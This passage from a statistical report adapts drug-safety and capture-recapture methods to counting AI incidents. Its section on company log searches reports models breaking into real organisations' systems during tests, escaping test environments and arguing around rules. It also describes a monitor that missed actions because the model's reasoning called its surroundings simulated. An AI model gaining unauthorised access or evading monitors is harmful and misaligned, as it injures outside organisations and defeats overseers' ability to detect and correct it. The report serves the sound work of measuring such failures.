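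A narrow comparison group can hide real problems, though. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, has 70 reports of anaemia against 23 expected. Comparing only patients with leukaemia, to account for anaemia caused by the disease itself, gives 33 reports against 36 expected. But a third of the reports in this narrower group involve three other drugs associated with anaemia, so even a real effect might not stand out. Similarly, if every chatbot leaks personal data, comparing chatbots only with each other will not reveal the problem.

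Looking only at severe incidents can also hide a real problem. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to harm the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. Among reports marked as serious, the excess disappears, with 261 reports against 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so even their less dangerous complaints often count as serious and stay in the analysis, while more of the minor complaints about other drugs drop out. If editors tend to rate anything involving a robotaxi as severe, a severity filter could hide an excess of robotaxi crashes in the same way.

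Sometimes the label is wrong. Lanadelumab has 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, against 0.6 expected, but that is the disease it treats. An incident database could similarly file a fraud-detection tool under "fraud".

### Many comparisons on few records

Up to 1998 there was one autism report, against an expected count of 0.03, a raw ratio of about 33. Fusaroli and colleagues did not count it as a signal because the interval was too wide. Ranking pairs by raw ratio would have put it near the top.

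Testing many pairs of developer and harm makes some false signals almost certain. With 20 developers and 7 kinds of harm, there are 140 comparisons. If nothing unusual is going on and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of crossing the threshold anyway, we should expect three or four false signals. Shrinkage makes extreme ratios rarer, but it does not guarantee any particular rate of false signals.

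*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* used a stricter rule to limit false positives. It required more than 100 reports of muscle breakdown for a drug and applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. Few AI developers have 100 records of any kind. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately account for multiple comparisons.

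### How well signals match known side effects

Evans and colleagues tested the PRR on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation.

Most signals pointed to real side effects, which is encouraging. But the 70% may be inflated, because doctors are more likely to recognise and report a side effect they have read about. The figure also leaves out known side effects that produced no signal. And these drugs had unusually many reports, so we should expect worse results from sparse data.

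The method can be fast. A retrospective analysis described by the FDA would have found a fault in the wires of an implanted heart device in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. The method is weaker for events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, which few doctors blame on a pill. Cutroneo and colleagues report that insurance claims and medical records could have revealed the heart attack risk of the painkiller rofecoxib about four years before side-effect reports did. Job rejections are also common, and few applicants would blame an algorithm for one.

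The size of a signal is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Cutroneo and colleagues summarise several comparisons of signal size with risk estimates from clinical trials and other studies. The correlations were only weak to moderate, and appeared only for some kinds of side effect. A PRR of 2.75 therefore doesn't mean that System A's users face 2.75 times the risk.

Fusaroli and colleagues wrote their 2025 critique because so many researchers were ignoring these limits. They blame free public databases, deceptively simple calculations and large language models for a surge in papers that draw conclusions about causes from disproportionality alone. They work through 14 cases from VigiBase, including most of those above, and conclude that the method should support a decision but never settle it. They think nearly every such analysis violates at least one of the method's assumptions, but can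 still be useful if the violations are minor. They deliberately used anecdotal cases, so we don't know how often each error happens.

One of their cases, the asthma drug montelukast, shows no signal, with 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight against 37 expected. Experts identified the problem in 2009 by reading 16 reports from eight countries. A few details in those reports were better evidence than the ratio: in four of them the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient started again.

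Researchers disagree about whether better statistics can help. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, argue in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that new reporting guidelines will not overcome many of the method's inherent limits, such as the noise in its results. Fusaroli and colleagues are more hopeful about dividing reports into well-chosen subgroups. The insulin case supports them, but subgrouping worked there because someone already knew how diabetes affects strokes, and nobody yet has comparable knowledge about most AI harms.

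### Why shares cannot rank systems

Because the overall level of harm cancels out, a system that causes every type of harm at an equally high rate shows no signal. The shares of a system's records also add up to 100%, so a large share for one harm lowers the others. System A's PRR for everything except privacy is 75% ÷ 91%, or 0.83, even if its rate of other harms is the highest in the industry.

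A developer can create a signal by making its system safer. If A's developer halved the system's non-privacy failures and left its privacy failures unchanged, A would have 30 privacy records among 75. Privacy's share would rise to 40% and the PRR to 4.4.

The signal can also point to the less harmful of two systems. Suppose systems C and D are used equally, and a database records every harm from both.

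| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| All harms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Privacy harms | 100 | 20 |
| Privacy's share | 10% | 20% |

D has a PRR of 2 for privacy compared with C, even though C causes five times as many privacy harms as D and ten times as many harms overall.

Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality analysis to compare the safety of drugs. Such a comparison would ideally require evidence that the drugs had equal overall reporting rates and that no particular effects had received special attention. They also warn against treating the absence of a signal as an endorsement of safety.

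A narrow comparison can still be informative. Doctors had used two thyroid drugs, propylthiouracil and methimazole, interchangeably in children for over 60 years. The FDA found strong signals of severe liver injury for propylthiouracil and none for methimazole, and doctors now largely restrict propylthiouracil to women in early pregnancy. The two drugs had similar patients, and the FDA was comparing them on a single harm. Two general-purpose chatbots with similar users might be compared in the same way, but the comparison would not rank their overall safety.

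### Has anyone tried this on AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents as of December 2026. The closest method is from Dai and colleagues, who explicitly exclude catalogues such as the AI Incident Database (AIID). They tested it on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to suffer more harm. The method requires each group's share of all users, which incident databases can't provide.

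*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* has close to the data this analysis needs. It assigns one main failure mode to each of its incidents involving children, then counts how often each mode occurs with each category of harm. Dividing these observed counts by expected counts would be a short further step. However, the counts describe failure modes rather than developers.

The United States already collects adverse event reports on AI medical devices, much as it does for drugs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* links 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. The vast majority concern two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Their failures would dominate any comparison group and mask those of the other devices.

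The best data for a first attempt are probably the AIID incidents that MIT's AI Incident Tracker has sorted by kind of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version with 1,498 incidents, each with a field for the alleged developer. The right-hand column below shows how many incidents of each kind we would expect for a developer with 60 records and an average mix.

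| Kind of harm | Incidents | Expected among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 22.7 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 12.6 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 9.7 |
| Misinformation | 196 | 7.9 |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 4.5 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 1.7 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 1.0 |

These numbers are small. If the developer had 9 privacy and security incidents, twice the expected number, its ROR would be 2.3 with an interval from 1.1 to 4.8, which is barely a signal. A developer with 40 records and 6 such incidents, also twice the expected number, would have an interval from 0.9 to 5.5, which is not a signal.

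After a Bonferroni correction for ten developers and seven kinds of harm, a developer would need about 140 records for the analysis to detect a doubling in the share that involve privacy and security. OpenAI and Meta have that many, based on the shares MIT attributes to them, and at most a few others could. The analysis is therefore feasible only for the best-known companies, whose failures also attract the most selective attention.

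A usable design could run as follows.

1. Fix the list of developers, the kinds of harm and the threshold before looking at any results.
2. Merge records that describe the same event, and flag clusters that come from one lawsuit or from an editor's deliberate search.
3. Leave out incidents with no named developer, then repeat the analysis with them in the comparison group, since scams by unidentified tools could distort its mix.
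4. Calculate the ROR and its interval for each developer and kind of harm, first against all other developers and then against makers of similar products.
5. Remove the most heavily recorded developer from the comparison group and see whether new signals appear.
6. Plot each signal by quarter alongside major news stories and new model releases.
7. State how much extra attention it would take to explain the signal away.
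8. Read every record behind each signal that remains.

The ROR suits this table better than the EBGM. DuMouchel's method estimates what is typical from a very large table, while this one has only 70 counts, from 10 developers and 7 kinds of harm. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) praises DuMouchel's work but points out that simple versions of the approach understate uncertainty, because they treat the fitted distribution as if it were known exactly. With 70 counts, the uncertainty about that distribution could be large. Analysts could add a fully Bayesian calculation, which would allow for this uncertainty, as a check.

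A second dataset could test whether the signals depend on one team's labels. Allmendinger and colleagues have labelled their 1,901 incidents by company and type of risk. Their published examples link each label to the passage that supports it, so readers can check why an incident counts as a privacy failure. Because the two datasets overlap, agreement between them would be evidence about the labelling, not the underlying harm.

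AI researchers can test the remaining signals more easily than drug regulators can. Asking a patient to take a suspect drug again may be dangerous, but if the chatbot version that failed is still available, a tester can give it the same prompt a thousand times and try the prompt on rival chatbots too. This would measure the failure rate for that prompt without relying on incident reports.

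## Estimating and correcting for unequal detection

Major surgery can cause blood clots in the veins, and American hospitals publish how often this happens to their patients. Many clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans more patients finds more clots and can look worse than one that rarely scans. Medical researchers call this *surveillance bias*. Uneven scrutiny of AI systems causes the same problem, but hospitals are easier to study because their billing records show how often they scanned patients.

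### Hospitals that scan more find more

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, used insurance claims for 954,926 discharges after major operations at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. The rate of recorded clots, adjusted for the patients' risk, rose steadily from the group that scanned least to the group that scanned most.

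| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 discharges | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals in the top group did 5.2 times as many scans as those in the bottom group and recorded 2.7 times as many clots. There were roughly 16 recorded clots per 100 scans in the bottom group and 8 in the top group, which suggests that the extra scans went to patients with weaker signs of a clot. If the top group had scanned more because its patients got more clots, we would expect scans to find clots about equally often in both groups.

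The paper also scored hospitals on signs of quality, such as accreditations. The highest-scoring quarter followed the rules on preventing clots 95.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the lowest-scoring quarter. Yet the highest-scoring quarter recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, so a patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid the better ones.

Some of the difference may be real. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014) notes that critics questioned these results because the risk adjustment relied on administrative data, which may not show how ill the patients were.

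Routine scanning gives more direct evidence of how many clots hospitals miss. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, a trial protocol, cites a study of trauma patients given weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found. A hospital that scanned only when a doctor suspected a clot might have recorded about one in seven.

### AI companies search their logs

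On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each incident, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

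Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so the rate is 2.1 per 100,000 if we count incidents instead of runs.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody had recorded any of them before the review. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

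The July review missed a fourth incident, from January. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that the AI-driven search it had used to select transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included the incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

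Those four incidents involved seven runs. Seven in 481 million is almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure of six in 141,006, but this doesn't show that Claude was that much safer, because the wider search included training environments, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and logs of subagents (copies of a model that handle parts of a task). Most of these probably gave Claude far less opportunity to break into anything.

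OpenAI's incident count was still rising in the autumn. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story, cites an estimate of roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, with more appearing as staff read the logs. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that roughly 50 petabytes of material were under review.

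*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, gave a far larger number. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around restrictions, in internal tests and in the real world. In some tests, staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

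The tens of thousands therefore can't be added to or compared with Anthropic's four. Mills cites a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed those tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents without any effect on the outside world.

The choice of unit can also inflate a count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions against real people and organisations in its tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model. The institute's researchers tied all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so a database could reasonably list 19 records or only a few.

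### Dividing by the recording probability

If we know the recording probability, the correction is simple:

**estimated harms = records ÷ recording probability**

If a hospital catches 14% of clots and records 10, the estimated total is 10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71. Each recorded clot therefore represents about seven, including six that the hospital missed.

The recording probability usually differs between kinds of harm, so each kind needs its own weight. Suppose a company's logs contain 20 break-ins, recorded with a probability of 80%, and 20 minor rule violations, recorded with a probability of 10%. Dividing each count by its own probability gives estimates of 25 break-ins and 200 violations, or 225 cases. Dividing all 40 records by the average probability, 45%, would give only about 89.

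This method, called inverse weighting, weights each record by one divided by its chance of being recorded. It can't account for a kind of harm that has no chance of being recorded, because there are no records to weight. Anthropic's July review, for example, had no chance of finding the January incident because it didn't cover those transcripts.

The correction is also more sensitive to errors in the recording probability when that probability is low. The table below shows the estimates for 20 records and how they change if the probability is wrong by five percentage points.

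| Assumed recording probability | Estimated harms | Range if the probability is off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 24 to 27 |
| 50% | 40 | 36 to 44 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 to 133 |
| 10% | 200 | 133 to 400 |
| 6% | 333 | 182 to 2,000 |

A five-point error barely matters at 80%, but at 6% it leaves us unable to say whether there were 200 harms or 2,000.

Chance adds to the uncertainty even if we know the recording probability exactly. With 200 harms and a recording probability of 10%, we expect 20 records, but the actual number will typically be off by about 4.2. Each record stands for ten harms, so the estimate of total harms will typically be off by about 42. If the probability were 80%, the typical error would be about 7.

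### Planting known cases

A company can measure the recording probability by planting cases in its logs and counting how many its reviewers find. Suppose it plants 50 cases and the reviewers find 40 of them, along with 24 real ones. The recording probability is then about 80%, so there are probably about 30 real cases (24 ÷ 0.8), of which the reviewers missed about six.

With only 50 planted cases, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which gives 27 to 36 real cases. Allowing for luck in which real cases the reviewers found widens the range to about 24 to 38.

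Testing a poor detector takes many more planted cases. To estimate a recording probability of 80% with a typical error of a tenth of its value, a company would need to plant about 25 cases. For a probability of 10% it would need about 900, and for 1% about 9,900.

The result also depends on whether the planted cases are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers find 80% of the planted cases but only half of the real ones, the 24 real cases they found came from a total of 48, not the estimated 30. People who invent test cases tend to think of obvious failures, so the detection rate measured on planted cases is probably too high.

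The company must also plant the cases before it selects runs for review. If Anthropic had planted cases among the 141,006 runs it had already selected, its reviewers might have found every one and still missed the January incident. To test the selection as well, it would have needed to plant cases in its full archive before the search began.

Known real incidents can serve as planted cases. The scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A detector that finds only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. These four may also have been easier to detect than average, since earlier searches had already found them.

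Anthropic also checked whether two of its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. One was the filter that blocks dangerous actions when its coding product, Claude Code, works on its own. The other was a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the filter would have blocked | Result from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss |
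| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged, but probably only because the model had remarked on the harm |

The monitor probably missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

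The monitor would have caught two of the three incidents, but three cases are too few to put its recording probability at two thirds. They are consistent with anything from under 10% to 99%. The Mythos 5 result also suggests that the probability is much lower for failures in which a model convinces itself that nothing is real, so those failures need their own planted cases and their own weight.

Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an escape as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after the incidents to prevent this kind of failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

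### Reading a random sample

Reviewers can also check a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. If 1% of the sampled transcripts contain a real case, then about 1% of all unflagged transcripts do. This method doesn't depend on planted cases being realistic, because it uses real ones.

For rare events, though, the sample has to be very large. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, and its reviewers read 3,000 unflagged ones and find no incidents. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 0.1%, so up to about 100 incidents could have gone undetected in the 100,000 runs. The planted cases suggested about six missed incidents. That estimate is much more precise, but it relies on the planted cases being realistic.

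If harmful runs occur at the rate Anthropic found in July, reviewers would need to read about 70,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs in the four incidents, so nobody could review that many by hand.

Reviewers are more likely to find cases if they read a larger share of the suspicious transcripts, and they can correct for this by giving each case found there a smaller weight. In Anthropic's wider search, for example, they could sample separately from the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and from the remaining 472 million. Even if they found no cases in 3,000 transcripts from the smaller group, that group could still contain about 9,200.

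Random samples work much better for common failures. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. If those rates are roughly right, a random sample of 3,000 episodes would contain about 50 to 100 examples.

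With so many flags, it isn't practical to check them all by hand, so the correction also has to allow for false alarms:

**true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 2% of all episodes, catches 80% of real cases (its detection rate) and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true share of real cases is 1.5% ÷ 79.5%, or about 1.9%. If the false-alarm rate were 1.9% instead, the true share would be about 0.1%. A small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore change the estimate more than a large error in the detection rate.

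Human readers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. If the people who read the sample miss the same kinds of cases as the classifier, their review will not reveal those cases.

### Two counts of the same material

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, studied the same problem in factories, where one inspector's counts cannot separate the defect rate from the detection rate. The paper shows that a second, independent inspector can solve the problem even if nobody knows which defects both inspectors found. It assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution. An item with many defects then tends to give both inspectors a high count, and the strength of this link depends on how much each of them detects.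 Statisticians measure the link as a covariance:

**defects per item = (first inspector's average × second inspector's average) ÷ covariance of their counts**

Suppose there are an average of 10 defects per item, and the inspectors detect 40% and 70% of them. Their average counts are 4 and 7, and the covariance is 10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Using only the two sets of counts, the formula recovers the correct average, 4 × 7 ÷ 2.8 = 10.

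In simulations with these values and 100 items, the estimate averaged 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 500 items, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. The estimate becomes less precise as either detection rate approaches zero. By the paper's formula, if both inspectors detected 10% of defects, the standard deviation with 100 items would be about 10, as large as the quantity being estimated.

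An AI company could have two different monitors count suspicious actions in the same batches of transcripts. But batches of AI transcripts differ much more than items from a production line. Both monitors will count many suspicious actions in a batch of hacking exercises and few in a batch of poetry. This increases the covariance between their counts and makes the monitors seem to catch a larger share of suspicious actions than they do. If the number of suspicious actions per batch has twice the variance of a Poisson distribution with the same mean, the formula gives half the true number.

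When reviewers can match individual cases, the overlap between their lists usually gives a more precise estimate, which is the idea behind capture-recapture.

### Models of under-reported counts

Researchers who have records from many places or products can use a statistical model to estimate separately how the harm rate varies with some features, such as product type, and how the recording probability varies with others, such as the number of technology journalists in a country.

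The model can separate reporting from harm only if at least one feature affects reporting without affecting harm. The number of technology journalists in a country may not meet this condition, because countries with many of them probably also adopt new AI products early, when the products may be less safe. If so, the model will attribute some real harm to better reporting.

Even with a suitable feature, such a model usually shows only how recording probabilities compare, not how high they are. It might estimate that harms in one country are three times as likely to be recorded as those in another, but the probabilities could be 90% and 30% or 3% and 1%.

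The analyst has to supply the missing level, often as a *prior*, a judgment made before seeing the counts of how plausible each value is. Suppose a system has 20 records from 100 million uses, or 0.2 per million, and the prior range for the recording probability is 5% to 20%. The harm rate is then between 1 and 4 per million, before allowing for chance. More records would reduce the effect of chance but not narrow this range.

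Outside data can replace much of the guesswork about how many harms are recorded. Suppose a chatbot has 2 records per million uses in a country where the law requires reporting, and 0.2 in a similar country where reporting is voluntary. If people use it in the same way in both countries, a harm is ten times as likely to be recorded where reporting is required. If an audit shows that mandatory reporting captures 90% of harms, voluntary reporting captures about 9%. Analysts could apply the 9% figure to similar products in the second country, but it would be less reliable for a product that receives more or less press attention.

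Police records of road accidents have the same gap because drivers don't report every minor crash. Road safety researchers also rely on outside surveys to measure it.

### When only a range is known

If nobody can justify a single recording probability, it is more honest to calculate the harm rate for the lowest and highest plausible values. The two invented systems from the start had 0.2 recorded harms per million uses for System A and 0.25 for System B. If each system's recording probability could be between 5% and 20%, A's harm rate is between 1 and 4 per million uses and B's is between 1.25 and 5. These ranges mostly overlap, so we can't tell from them which system is safer.

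A comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities:

**B's harm rate ÷ A's harm rate = 1.25 × (A's recording probability ÷ B's recording probability)**

A is used more heavily than B, so its failures might well attract more attention. If A's harms are at least as likely to be recorded as B's, then B is at least 1.25 times as harmful per use, whatever the two probabilities are. This bound ignores chance, which matters with only 5 records for B. If B's harms could be up to three times as likely to be recorded as A's, the ratio of B's harm per use to A's could be as low as 0.42, and A might be the more harmful system.

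It is hard to justify even an assumption about whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's incidents are more likely to be recorded. Both companies searched their logs in 2026, but they searched different kinds of material and may have defined an incident differently. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose, so it would have looked safer than either.

### Harms that are hard to miss

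Another approach is to count only harms that almost always leave a record, such as deaths, so that differences in scrutiny can distort the comparison only slightly.

Even when a death is noticed, its cause can be missed. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a review of autopsies on intensive-care patients, in which 28% showed at least one misdiagnosis. Clots that had travelled to the lungs were among the leading potentially fatal conditions that doctors missed. Similarly, a coroner will record a suicide but may never learn that the person had spent weeks discussing it with a chatbot.

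Deaths are also rare, so chance has a large effect on yearly counts. Suppose two systems are used equally, one causes 5,000 harms a year and the other 2,500, and one harm in 1,000 is fatal. We would expect 5 deaths a year from the first and 2.5 from the second. In nearly one year in four, the more dangerous system would cause no more deaths than the safer one.

The comparison also assumes that deaths make up a similar share of each system's harms. A medical chatbot may cause few harms, a large share of them deaths, while an image generator may humiliate thousands of people without killing anyone.

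Serious harms can go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, though all of them would surely have considered a break-in serious. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, October 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Counting only break-ins would therefore not remove the effect of unequal searching.

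### Adjusting for media attention

Since press coverage brings incidents into databases, it seems natural to divide incident counts by a measure of attention. Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term, is free and covers most well-known products. Abraham and colleagues included media attention when they adjusted their counts of deepfake incidents.

However, real harm also attracts attention. In the invented example below, a system's records triple from one month to the next for one of two reasons.

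| | First month | Second month, if harm triples | Second month, if only attention triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Records | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Search index | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Records per index point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adjustment correctly shows no rise in harm if a celebrity's remark tripled attention to the system and nothing else changed. But it also shows no rise if the system became three times as harmful and people searched for news about it, hiding the increase we wanted to detect. The records and the search index are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which one happened.

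Dividing by attention also assumes that records rise in proportion to it. If four times as much attention produces only twice as many records, the adjusted figure will halve even though the system hasn't changed. A regression can estimate the relationship from past data instead, but those data reflect both attention and how safe the systems were.

Search figures have their own faults. Google Trends sets the busiest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to it, so a later spike can shrink all the earlier values. It also counts a search for a chatbot's price the same as a search prompted by news of a scandal.

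Changes in attention are more useful for estimating detection when the system's own failures did not cause them. A product launch or a stock market listing can lead reporters to investigate a company whose systems have not changed. If most of the records that follow describe older events, the increase in records roughly shows how strongly attention affects the recording probability.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic's count of known break-ins of this kind, dated by disclosure, rose from none before the search to three in July and four by September. But all four happened before the search began, one of them as early as January. The Reuters story reports that Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look.

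## Capture-recapture across incident databases

A company can search its own logs for incidents it missed, but outsiders usually have only public databases. With capture-recapture, they can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents neither contains.

### The basic estimate

The name comes from wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. Nichols (2022), in *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, explains that the share of marked animals in a representative second sample should be close to their share in the whole population. With databases, an entry on the first list takes the place of a mark. If the first list has n₁ incidents, the second has n₂, and m incidents are on both, then for a total of N incidents:

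**m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N**

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 are in both. The first database contains a third of the incidents in the second, so it probably contains a third of all incidents, and the total is about 600. The two databases contain 300 distinct incidents, so about 300 are in neither.

The formula overestimates on average when the lists share few incidents, and it fails when they share none, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

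**N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

With 50 shared incidents it hardly matters, since the estimate only falls from 600 to 594.

### Four assumptions

- *The population is closed.* Both lists must draw on one fixed set of incidents. If one list includes hazards or covers an extra year, some of its entries could never appear on the other.
- *The matching is correct.* The analyst must recognise when two entries describe the same incident.
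- *The lists are independent.* Being on one list must not change an incident's chance of being on the other.
- *Every incident has the same chance of being on a given list.* If the lists are otherwise independent, it is enough for one of them to meet this condition, so a single random sample can make up for a biased database.

News-based lists clearly fail the last condition, because reporters cover some incidents far more readily than others.

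### Newsworthy and obscure incidents

In a hypothetical set of 500 incidents, 100 are newsworthy and 400 are obscure. Two databases are compiled separately, but each contains 60% of the newsworthy incidents and 5% of the obscure ones.

| | Newsworthy | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| On each list | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| On both lists | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 100 | 400 | 173 |

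The estimate for all incidents together is 80 × 80 ÷ 37, or 173, about a third of the true total. It is too low because both lists contain mostly newsworthy incidents, so 46% of one list's entries also appear on the other. The analyst would conclude that each database contains nearly half of all incidents, when each contains 16%.

The usual 95% interval around this estimate is about 143 to 200. It accounts for chance but not for a failed assumption. If an assumption fails, larger lists of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

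Splitting the incidents by newsworthiness gives estimates of 100 and 400, which are both correct, but the estimate of 400 obscure incidents depends on a single match. Two matches would give 200, and about a third of the time there would be no match and so no estimate. Chapman's version is safer and gives 21 × 21 ÷ 2 − 1, or about 220 obscure incidents, but it tends to be too low with so few matches.

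Splitting also requires a way to tell which incidents are obscure. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to sort incidents into hidden classes with different reporting patterns. It found that incidents with more deaths were more likely to be reported. According to the paper, some dependence between reporting channels may remain within the classes, which would typically make its estimate of unreported incidents too low.

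### Why two lists cannot reveal their own dependence

The two invented databases never copied from each other, yet they are dependent overall, because an incident on one list is probably newsworthy and therefore likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, measure this with an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being on the second list for incidents that are on the first and for incidents that are not. With that ratio, we can write:

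**missed incidents = odds ratio × (only on first × only on second) ÷ on both**

If the two lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1. In the example, 43 incidents are only on the first list, 43 are only on the second, and 37 are on both, so the formula gives 43 × 43 ÷ 37, or about 50 missed incidents. Adding the 123 recorded incidents gives 173 again. Using the true odds ratio, about 7.5, gives the correct figure of 377 missed incidents.

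An analyst can't calculate the 7.5 from the two lists, because the calculation requires the number of incidents on neither list. The lists give three counts, but the model has four unknowns: the total number of incidents, the share that each list captures, and the dependence between the lists.

### Three or more lists

Three lists supply seven counts: the incidents on all three, on each pair only, and on each list alone. A *log-linear model* treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is one base term, one term for each list and one for each pair of lists, which makes seven. The pair terms allow any two lists to share more incidents, or fewer, than independence would predict. For lists A, B and C, the model's estimate is:

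**missed = (all three × only A × only B × only C) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)**

This formula assumes that the dependence between A and B is the same among incidents on list C as among those not on it. An eighth term, for all three lists together, would relax that assumption. But estimating it requires an eighth count, the number of incidents on no list, which is what we are trying to find.

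Adding a fourth list makes it possible to estimate the three-way terms, but it also introduces a four-way term that can't be estimated. However many lists there are, the highest-order dependence can never be checked from the data, because that would require knowing the number of incidents that appear on none of them.

Suppose we add a third database that also records 60% of newsworthy incidents and 5% of obscure ones. Together, the three databases would contain about 151 distinct incidents.

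| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen, any two lists | 173 |
| Chao's lower bound | 200 |
| Sample coverage, adjusted for dependence | 235 |
| Log-linear model with all pair terms | 277 |
| True total | 500 |

The log-linear model fits all seven counts exactly, but its estimated total leaves out almost half of the incidents. Multiplying its estimate of the incidents that no database recorded by 2.8 would give the right total, and the resulting model would fit the seven counts just as well.

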